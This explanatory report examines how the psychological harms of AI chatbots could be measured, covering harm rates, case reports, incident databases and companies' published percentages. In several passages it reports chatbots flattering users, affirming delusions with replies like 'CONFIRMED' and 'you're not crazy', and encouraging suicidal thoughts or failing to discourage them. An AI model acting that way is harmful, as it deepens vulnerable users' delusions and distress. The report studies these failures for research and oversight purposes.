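# Why measuring the psychological harm of AI chatbots depends on data the companies hold

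## What is a harm rate, and which data does it need?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Some, like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose, while others, like Character.AI and Replika, offer companions or fictional characters. OpenAI said in February 2026 that 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Since 2024, journalists, plaintiffs and clinicians have linked some chatbot conversations to serious psychological harm.

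Four harms recur in these accounts. Delusions are "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", a psychiatric definition quoted in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Suicidal crises range from thoughts of suicide to attempts and deaths. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that the user finds hard to give up, and social withdrawal means seeing less and less of other people. These harms often occur together. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered from affected users and people close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. More than half mentioned isolation, 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned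 a death by suicide.

Whether chatbots cause any of this is in dispute. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, no reported case has established a causal link. A chatbot may have triggered the delusion, amplified it, or merely become part of a psychosis that was already developing (psychosis is the wider condition in which delusions occur alongside hallucinations or disordered thought). Because of this uncertainty, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead of the popular "AI psychosis".

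Individual cases also don't show how common the harm is. Measuring that requires a harm rate, which is the number of harmed people or harmful events (the numerator) divided by the number of people, conversations or hours of use among which they occurred (the denominator). Journalists, support groups and courts can supply some of the numerator, but the data for the denominator is mostly on the companies' servers.

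### Cases, people and time

*Introduction to Epidemiology*, a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, summarizes the epidemiologist's job as counting, dividing and comparing. Counting requires a case definition, which is a written rule for what counts as a case. For many infections the rule includes a laboratory test, but there is no such test for delusions, and clinicians reading the same account may disagree. For about 71% of the accounts in the study by Morrin and colleagues, the paired raters agreed on whether delusions were present. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.52. A third rater settled the disagreements.

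The figure of 102 excludes accounts that the raters marked "possibly mentioned", which a broader definition would have included. The CDC explains that a broad definition catches nearly all the true cases but also some false ones, while a strict definition includes fewer false cases but misses more true ones. Either can be right for its purpose, but comparing one company's count under a broad definition with another's under a strict one can mislead.

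Exposure here means contact with a chatbot that could lead to the harm under study. Researchers can measure it in people, conversations, messages or time, and the choice of unit changes the harm rate.

Prevalence is the share of a group that has a condition, or shows a sign of it, in a stated period. *Measures of Disease Frequency*, an open textbook chapter from Oregon State University, gives the example of 5,000 students in dormitories. If 400 of them have flu at some point in the winter term, the prevalence for that term is 8%. The percentages OpenAI published in October 2025 are also prevalences. They give the share of users whose conversations in a given week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning.

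Incidence counts new cases only. Someone who already had delusions before first opening a chatbot can add to the prevalence among users but not to the incidence. The simplest version, the incidence proportion or risk, divides the new cases by the number of people at risk when the study began. But people join late, drop out, or fall ill halfway through, so epidemiologists often divide by person-time instead, the total time for which the members of the group were under observation and still at risk:

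incidence rate = new cases ÷ total person-time at risk

The Oregon State University chapter gives an example of ten imaginary people followed for a year. Four enrol late, researchers lose track of one in April, and three develop the disease, after which their time is no longer counted. The total is 87 person-months, so the rate is 3 ÷ 87, or about 3.4 new cases per 100 person-months (roughly 4 per 10 person-years).

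Chatbot users come and go in this way. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 active users of Character.AI. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those had given up chatbots altogether. Counting a full year of use for all 1,182 would make the denominator far too large and the rate too low.

Prevalence and incidence can also change separately, because prevalence depends on how long the condition lasts as well as how often it begins. If a change to a chatbot made delusions last twice as long without causing additional ones, prevalence would rise while incidence stayed the same.

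### Two services and their reports

In a hypothetical example, service A has 600 million users and service B has 6 million. Over the same year, 300 people report psychological harm from service A and 30 from service B. Service B has the higher rate, with 5 reports per million users compared with 0.5 for A. A newspaper that compared only the counts would call A ten times as dangerous as B.

Even this is a rate of reports, not of harm. Most people who are harmed will never tell a journalist, a regulator or a support group, and the share who do may differ between services. If one case in a hundred is reported at service A, but one in five at service B, which has been in the news, the order of the two services reverses again.

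| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 million | 6 million |
| Reports in a year | 300 | 30 |
| Reports per million users | 0.5 | 5 |
| Share of cases reported (assumed) | 1% | 20% |
| Cases per million users, on that assumption | 50 | 25 |

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify the three quantities that a raw count of incidents mixes together. In the form of an equation:

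reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm reported

Nobody can calculate the harm rate from the number of reported cases alone. A company's user figures would supply the exposure, but the share of cases that get reported would still be unknown.

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. In its March 2005 *Guidance for Industry*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers that reporting rates can "by no means be considered incidence rates". Under-reporting is usually substantial, and its extent varies with the seriousness of the event, publicity and how new the product is. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* gives a similar warning about the agency's public database of reports. The agency still wants manufacturers to calculate the reporting rate, as a clue. If that rate exceeds the rate at which the event normally occurs, the true rate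 may well be high enough to worry about. A low reporting rate does not show that the product is safe, since cases may have gone unreported.

### What the companies hold

Company data that would help fall into three kinds: usage denominators, intensity distributions and session logs linked by user over time.

Usage denominators are counts of users, broken down by age, country, model and feature. Without them, nobody can tell whether one group of users or one version of a chatbot carries a higher risk than another. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, which may reflect only its market share. Thirteen of the 185 accounts concern people under 18, which could be many or few depending on how many minors use chatbots.

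The dates are hard to interpret for the same reason. In accounts that say when the harm began, the dates cluster in mid-2025. In April of that year, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), and ChatGPT gained memory that carried over between chats. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes, along with the possibility that more people were using chatbots by then. Monthly user counts for each model, and for users with memory switched on, would help to separate these explanations, because the rate of harm would have stayed flat if cases rose only in proportion to use.

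Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the rate without such counts, using web-traffic shares, published user totals and OpenAI's percentages. They estimated that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore grew by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates assume that people on other services behave like people on ChatGPT. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini that could be used to test this assumption.

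An intensity distribution shows how many people use a chatbot at each level, from asking for a recipe once a month to talking for hours every day. Researchers need it to tell whether risk rises with the amount of use and how many users have had enough exposure to be at risk. The FDA lists the same gap among the weaknesses of the denominators used for drug harm rates, because they may include patients whose dose was too low or whose treatment was too short to have an effect.

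Suppose that 1% of service A's users, 6 million people, talk to it for more than an hour a day, and that all 300 reports come from them. Their reporting rate is then 50 per million, a hundred times the service's average. Averages can also mislead when comparing services. Service B has ten times as many reports per user as service A, but if its users also spend ten times as long with it, the two services have the same number of reports per hour of use. Measuring person-time in calendar time does not solve this problem, because a year of occasional questions and a year of nightly conversations each count as one person-year.

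The same problem affects real reports. Morrin and colleagues found intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts, or 23%. Intensive users are over-represented about elevenfold in those accounts if they make up 2% of all chatbot users, but not at all if they make up 23%.

A session log is the stored record of a conversation, including its text, times, model version and settings. Logs linked by user put all of one person's conversations in sequence, ideally under a code instead of a name. They help researchers work out the order of events, such as whether the user brought up a strange belief before the chatbot endorsed it, or whether low mood came before or after the long nights of chatting. Researchers cannot work this out from unlinked conversations, however many they have.

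Unlinked conversations also cannot yield an incidence rate. If a company finds 1,000 users with signs of delusion in every week of a year, the number of people affected could range from 1,000, if they are the same people each week, to 52,000, if they are different people each week.

The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, illustrated this point in August 2026 with the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Court filings show that he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and that it became his confidant over the following months. Anyone reading a single early session would have seen only schoolwork. The sequence came to light only because his family found the records and sued OpenAI. The Center advised the family's lawyers and argues that ChatGPT contributed to the death, so it is not neutral, but its list of what researchers need is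 sound: transcripts that follow an anonymised user across sessions, information on features such as memory, and a way to link the transcripts to demographics and measures of health or loneliness. That link is needed because chat logs don't record what happens after the user closes the app, such as a hospital admission the next morning.

Some people donate their own histories to researchers. But *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a proposal for studying chatbot users over long periods, notes that private corporations own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term data, and calls this a large bottleneck.

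### Distress without chatbots

Even if a researcher obtained all of this and could state exactly how often chatbot users become depressed, the figure would not show how much of the depression chatbots caused, because people also become depressed without them. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a US government study in which 18.1% of adolescents aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, when ChatGPT was barely a year old. At that rate, about 181,000 of every million teenage users would have an episode in a single year even if chatbots had no effect.

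What is needed is a comparison group, people who resemble the users but lack the exposure. Two formulas then express the difference:

rate ratio = incidence rate among users ÷ incidence rate in the comparison group

excess risk = risk among users − risk in the comparison group

In a smoking study that CDC cites, lung cancer killed 0.57 per 1,000 light smokers a year and 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers. The rate ratio is about 8, and the excess is 0.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the excess can be large even when the ratio is modest. If some disorder arose in 60 per 100,000 chatbot users a year and in 40 per 100,000 comparable non-users, the ratio would be 1.5. Among 600 million users, the excess of 20 per 100,000 would amount to 120,000 additional cases a year, provided that the chatbots were the cause.

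Most of the argument is about that proviso. Users and non-users differ in age, loneliness and much else, and companionship was the most common reason for use among the accounts in Morrin and colleagues. Illness may also lead people to chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people entering a first psychotic episode often use search engines to look up their odd perceptions, and that chatbots can replace search engines. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots are driving people mad or "just catching the attention of people who were crazy already". The scoping review also describes ways chatbots could raise the risk of psychosis, including lost sleep and social withdrawal. Either explanation would produce a rate ratio above 1. For some conditions the ratio could fall below 1. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through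 Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative AI chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list.

A randomised trial deals with the problem of who chooses to use a chatbot by assigning people at random, but it is seldom practical for rare harms. FDA considers trials impractical in almost all cases when the event is less common than about 1 in 2,000 to 3,000. At the 50 cases per million assumed above for service A, researchers who gave the chatbot to 10,000 people for a year would expect half a case. They therefore have to study severe harms largely by observing ordinary use, where a fair comparison depends largely on which comparison group they choose. Light users of the same service, or users who received a model update a few weeks after everyone else, would probably resemble the affected users more closely than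 people who have never used a chatbot. The company's records would identify both groups.

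## What can case reports and incident counts show without a denominator?

A single well-documented case can show a harm is possible. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then began asking it for advice on self-development. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, and came to believe he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. He contacted several politicians and eventually entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

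The case shows that delusions can develop during heavy chatbot use in someone with no known history of mental illness. We can't tell from it whether the man would have stayed well without ChatGPT, or whether this happens to one heavy user in a hundred or one in a million.

### The Human Line Project's accounts

More cases help show what the harm typically looks like. Many of them come from the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. By June 2026 it had almost 450 stories from 31 countries, according to Mills Rodrigo. It had also supplied material for a study of 19 users' chat logs. Brisson had decided that collecting evidence of harm was the best way to bring about regulation.

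People often find the project through the news. One man interviewed by Michigan Public (2026) contacted the group after a newspaper article mentioned it. The Pulitzer Center reports that another man, who had become psychotic while talking to the chatbot Grok, came across a story about Brisson after he had recovered. Someone who missed the coverage, or who still believed what the chatbot had told them, would be much less likely to write in.

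The King's College London study by Morrin and colleagues used responses to a form on the project's website from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. The team started with 237 responses and removed those that were empty, duplicated or too short to use. That left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians found delusions in 46 of the first-hand accounts and 56 of the second-hand ones, 102 in total. Agreement between raters was moderate (kappa 0.52).

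Isolation appears in 84% of the second-hand accounts but only 31% of the first-hand ones. Loss of insight (not recognising one's beliefs as a sign of illness) appears in 60% of second-hand accounts and 22% of first-hand ones. Relatives may see what the affected person cannot, or they may write in only about the worst cases. The questions also affect the figures, because the second-hand form asked directly about isolation but not about earlier diagnoses. A psychiatric diagnosis therefore appears in 55% of first-hand accounts but only 9% of second-hand ones. The combined figure of 32% is probably too low even for this group, because it counts an unasked question as a "no".

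Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection". In drug safety, a signal is information that suggests a possible new causal link worth checking. The accounts meet that standard. They can help clinicians decide what to ask patients about and developers decide which chatbot behaviours to test. But nobody verified the accounts, they have no comparison group, and nobody knows how many users they were drawn from. They also provide little evidence about new cases, which are needed to calculate an incidence rate. The clinicians suspected a first episode of a new mental illness in 83 accounts, but their agreement on that question was low (kappa 0.35).

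Only 86 accounts give the month the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. The timing of the survey may explain some of this, along with the changes to ChatGPT and the growth in its use. The form's data begin in August 2025, when the events of that spring and summer were still recent, and end in February 2026, before people harmed that winter had much time to recover and report it.

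### Why 68% is not a measure of danger

ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 accounts, or 68%. Character.AI appears in 15, Gemini in eight, Claude in seven and Grok in five. Part of the gap may come from the second-hand form, which had boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI. Anyone reporting harm from Gemini, Claude or Grok had to tick "other" and type the name.

The larger problem is that ChatGPT's 68% share of the reports doesn't show how likely its users are to come to harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT gets between about 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI services. If every chatbot were equally dangerous and all users were equally likely to report harm, ChatGPT would still account for roughly two thirds of the reports.

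Dividing the reports by published user totals does not give a reliable comparison between chatbots. The rate is 0.14 reports per million users for ChatGPT, which has 900 million weekly users, 0.33 for Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, and about 0.01 for Gemini, which has 750 million. These rates make Character.AI look more than twice as dangerous as ChatGPT, and ChatGPT 13 times as dangerous as Gemini. But a monthly total includes people whom a weekly total leaves out, and none of the totals shows how long people spend talking to each chatbot. The counts for Character.AI (15) and Gemini (eight) are also so small that one newspaper story could change the ranking.

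### How drug regulators use reports

The drug reports described earlier come from spontaneous reporting, in which people notify a regulator or manufacturer when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for patients and health professionals but required of manufacturers. Britain's equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme, which *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes adapting to mental health harms from AI.

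Because the reports don't show how many people took a drug, analysts compare them with other reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the FDA's database for 2018 to 2024. Semaglutide is the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and dulaglutide is a related diabetes drug.

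| | Reports of panic attacks | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 87 (a) | 33,180 (b) |
| Dulaglutide | 28 (c) | 54,254 (d) |

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (87 ÷ 33,180) ÷ (28 ÷ 54,254) ≈ 5.1

Panic attacks make up about five times as large a share of the reports for semaglutide as for dulaglutide. The calculation doesn't use the number of patients, so the same reports would produce the same ratio whether semaglutide had one million users or 50 million.

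Analysts commonly treat such a result as a signal of disproportionate reporting if there are at least three reports and the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 1. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is a first screen. Clinicians then have to read the individual reports and check whether the suspected effect is new and plausible.

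Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it is equally common for all side effects. If people report one in ten of all semaglutide's side effects, a and b shrink together and the ratio stays the same. But if doctors stop reporting nausea because everyone already knows that semaglutide causes it, b falls and the ratio for panic attacks rises, even though no more patients have had one. Conversely, many reports of one well-known side effect can hide a rarer one, because they raise b and lower the rarer one's ratio.

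Publicity distorts the ratio by increasing reports of one harm. In July 2023, European and American regulators began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking semaglutide and similar drugs. Panic attacks made up 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports from 2018 to 2022, and 42 of every 10,000 in 2023 and 2024. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the prescription lowered the whole-period ratio against dulaglutide from 5.1 to 2.8. For reports received before July 2023, the adjusted ratio was 1.4, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.75, which is compatible with no difference. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits notoriety bias, the rise in reports that follows warnings and media attention. Reports of chatbot harm made after the lawsuits and news stories of 2025 are susceptible to the same bias.

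Whether semaglutide showed a signal for suicidal thoughts at all depended on the database and the comparison. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found one in the WHO's global database. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found none in the FDA's database.

The answer was much clearer from data with denominators. The FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also used insurance claims in its Sentinel System to compare about 1.2 million people starting these drugs with 1.1 million starting another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. In January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the weight-loss versions.

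Studies still find high reporting ratios. In *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026) found a ratio of 2.69 for semaglutide against tirzepatide, a newer competitor, in European reports on patients taking the drugs to lose weight. They warn that this doesn't establish a causal link. But in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that more than 66% of published analyses over-interpret their results, for example by calculating incidence from reports alone.

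A Yellow Card scheme for chatbots would still be worth having, mainly to find unexpected harms early, but it would be less useful for the harms already under discussion. Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports best suited to rare events that drugs often cause, and prefer health records for events that are common anyway. Depression and suicidal thoughts fall into the second group. Disproportionality analysis also requires a large background of other reports, and even a small database in this field has at least 500 reports. The Human Line Project's form has no such background because it collects accounts only from people who believe a chatbot did harm.

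### Incidents in the news

Two public databases collect AI incidents of every kind, mostly from news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. Volunteers submit articles for editors to review, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which had 9,218 incidents. It uses language models to sort news stories, and groups stories about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other. A death can therefore be counted again when the family sues months later.

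A harm reaches these databases only if someone notices it, recognises that AI played a part, records it and tells someone who publishes it. A sudden death in an English-speaking country is therefore far more likely to be included than a slow withdrawal from friends.

The results are unstable even for deaths and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful events in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that weren't individual cases. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed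 designed to promote harm.

In the OECD's database, matches rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. Anyone using these databases could report a threefold, tenfold or several-thousandfold rise, depending on how they counted.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to get around this problem. An analyst starts with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the harmful event to count and the period. For self-harm, the question is: of the conversations in a calendar year in which US users seek a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage such thoughts or acts, or fail to discourage them? Both exposure and harm are therefore counted in conversations, and a bad reply counts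 as harm whether or not the user was hurt.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, then turns to experts, and gives up if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Incident databases provide only a minimum estimate of total harm.

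The rate of harm is harm divided by exposure, and whether total harm rises or falls depends on how that rate and exposure change.

| Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Trajectory | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Urgent investigation and perhaps regulation |
| Falling | Rising | Mitigating | Close monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
| Rising | Falling | Concentrating | Protection for those still exposed |
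| Falling | Falling | Receding | Perhaps nothing further |

If the data are too weak to show either direction, the question is Unclassifiable. None of the trajectories describes the absolute amount of harm, which can grow for years while the label stays Mitigating.

Self-driving cars show how this works with good data. US regulators, who require companies to report certain crashes, recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used industry figures to estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per mile fell by about 42%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this result as "Mitigating", with a weight of 91%.

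### The self-harm estimate

No company or regulator publishes equivalent totals for chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues arrived at the estimates given earlier in three steps:

1. They combined ChatGPT's published user totals with its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users who are American. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024, rising to 243 million in December 2025.
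2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, the share that OpenAI gave in October 2025 for ChatGPT users whose conversations show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Over the year this comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that chatbots replied badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

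Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation in 2025 (33%) was 0.56 times its 2024 level (60%). The paper inverts the fraction, giving "3/1.7 = 0.55". The correct value of 3/1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation. The paper's written conclusion is still correct, and the classification is Mitigating.

Mengesha and colleagues give Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on rough judgments about error. The researchers judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then ran a simulation that drew values mostly within those ranges. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. They treat only the difference, about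 68%, as classifiable, and divide it between Mitigating and Escalating. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although both estimates here come from the same user numbers and the same 0.15%.

### If the percentage was different in 2024

The case study depends heavily on the 0.15% figure. OpenAI published it in late 2025 for its own users, but the case study applies it to every chatbot in every week from January 2024. The figure also covers signs of planning or intent, which is narrower than the monitoring question's "suicidal thoughts or self-harm".

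The percentage multiplies both harm and exposure, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends entirely on the assumed shares of bad replies. It restates OpenAI's test results, averaged over each year's conversations, and is not independent evidence of how chatbots responded to users. OpenAI's figures go back only to GPT-4o, so there are no test results for the first months of 2024.

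Applying OpenAI's results to other companies matters less for the direction of the trend. Suppose all other chatbots also started at 60% bad replies but made no progress in 2025. Because ChatGPT holds at least 60% of the market, the overall share of bad replies in 2025 would still be no more than about 44%. Harm per conversation would have risen only if the share had been lower in 2024 than in 2025, for instance because other companies' chatbots had become worse.

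The percentage does affect the totals and any rate that uses a different denominator. ChatGPT's weekly user count grew sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so early users may well have brought different problems to it than later users did. The table changes only the 2024 percentage in the case study. The last two columns apply the trajectory rules to the central estimates, first per relevant conversation and then per US chatbot user.

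| Assumed share in 2024 | Relevant conversations in 2024 | Harmful conversations in 2024 | Change in harmful conversations by 2025 | Verdict per conversation | Verdict per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.3 million | 0.8 million | Up fivefold | Mitigating | Escalating |
| 0.15% (as published) | 4 million | 2.4 million | Up by two thirds | Mitigating | Mitigating |
| 0.30% | 8 million | 4.8 million | Down by a sixth | Mitigating | Mitigating |
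| 0.50% | 13.3 million | 8 million | Down by half | Receding | Mitigating |

If the 2024 share was above 0.25%, the number of harmful conversations fell in 2025 instead of rising. If it was above 0.45%, exposure also fell, and the verdict per conversation changes to Receding. A lower share changes the verdict per user but not the verdict per conversation, because it means the proportion of users having these conversations rose from 2024 to 2025. If the share was below about 0.083%, a little over half of OpenAI's figure, the growth in these conversations outweighs the improvement in replies, and the average American chatbot user was more likely to receive a harmful reply in 2025 than in 2024.

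## What do the companies' published percentages measure?

The 0.15% used in the self-harm estimate comes from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated two percentages for each of three kinds of distress, the share of people using ChatGPT in a given week who showed signs of it and the share of all messages that did.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
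|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, converted the percentages into weekly user counts: 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of unusual attachment. Some users belong to more than one group, so the total is below 3 million, but OpenAI didn't give the overlap.

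The categories are narrower than they look. OpenAI's guide for labelling these conversations treats "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and the 0.07% covers only emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Someone who calmly believes that he and ChatGPT have discovered a new branch of physics may not be counted, although many accounts of chatbot delusions describe beliefs like this. The definition in the suicide row also changes between the columns.

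For psychosis and mania, the two columns together hint at how often these users' messages show signs of the conditions. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs (0.01 ÷ 0.07). If they send five times as many, about one in 35 does. OpenAI knows how many messages they send, so it could say which estimate is closer.

### What OpenAI has not released

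The percentages came with very little supporting data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published the same day, contains only test scores for two versions of the model. On deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, for example, the August version gave acceptable replies 27% of the time and the October version 93%. The addendum gives no error rates for the classifiers behind the six percentages and does not break them down by age, country or model. It also has no figures for earlier months or data on what happened to the users afterwards.

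Even the improvement in ChatGPT's replies is hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated that the October update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 60% to 21%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Readers can't work out the starting rate from the test scores, because OpenAI chose test cases that its models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Mengesha and colleagues based their shares of bad replies on OpenAI's tests, so the shares in real conversations may have been much lower.

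Platformer hoped for new figures within six months or a year. OpenAI has returned to the subject several times since then, apparently without updating any of the six figures. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total of weekly users and announced tests that simulate long conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described high-risk cases as rare without giving a number, and reported a 50% improvement in safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the new model in September, reports that the model replied more safely than its predecessor to simulated users in distress, but does not report how many real users were in distress.

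OpenAI has more recent measurements of real conversations. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI described comparing new models with old ones on live traffic before launch, and said it would keep measuring undesired replies afterwards. It reported the direction of each change and how confident it was, but no rates. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance (low confidence), and GPT-5.1 Thinking seemed better (high confidence). In March 2026, OpenAI reported no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried GPT-5.3 Instant on live traffic, and said it would investigate why this differed from its test results. These measurements all concern the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether more or fewer users are in distress.

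Even OpenAI may not have figures going back to the start of the problem. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. To fill the gap, OpenAI would have to run its current classifiers on old conversations, if it still has them. Future figures may not be comparable with earlier ones either. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates could "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

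### Anthropic's million and a half conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has explained its method in much more detail. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads people to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

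They used Clio, a tool that lets researchers study conversations through labels and summaries written by language models, without reading the conversations. A small model first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. When it rated the potential for distortion as moderate or severe, it also checked for evidence that the distortion had happened. Finally, Clio grouped similar conversations and summarized each group.

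The scale that comes closest to measuring delusion is "reality distortion potential". Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that intelligence agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". But the severe level also covers fabricated information, so not all of these conversations involved a delusion.

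Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They said that Claude had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The researchers looked for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% rate of severe cases does not give the share of severe cases that ended this way. They regard 0.048% as a probable minimum, since someone who acts on a false belief after closing the app may never mention it to Claude.

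Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week, the share of users with at least one severe conversation could be anywhere from 0.076% to 0.76%, depending on how many of the severe conversations came from the same users. The companies also looked for different behaviour. If a user says spies are following them and the chatbot gently disagrees, that user could count towards OpenAI's figure but not towards Anthropic's, which requires the chatbot to have gone along with the idea.

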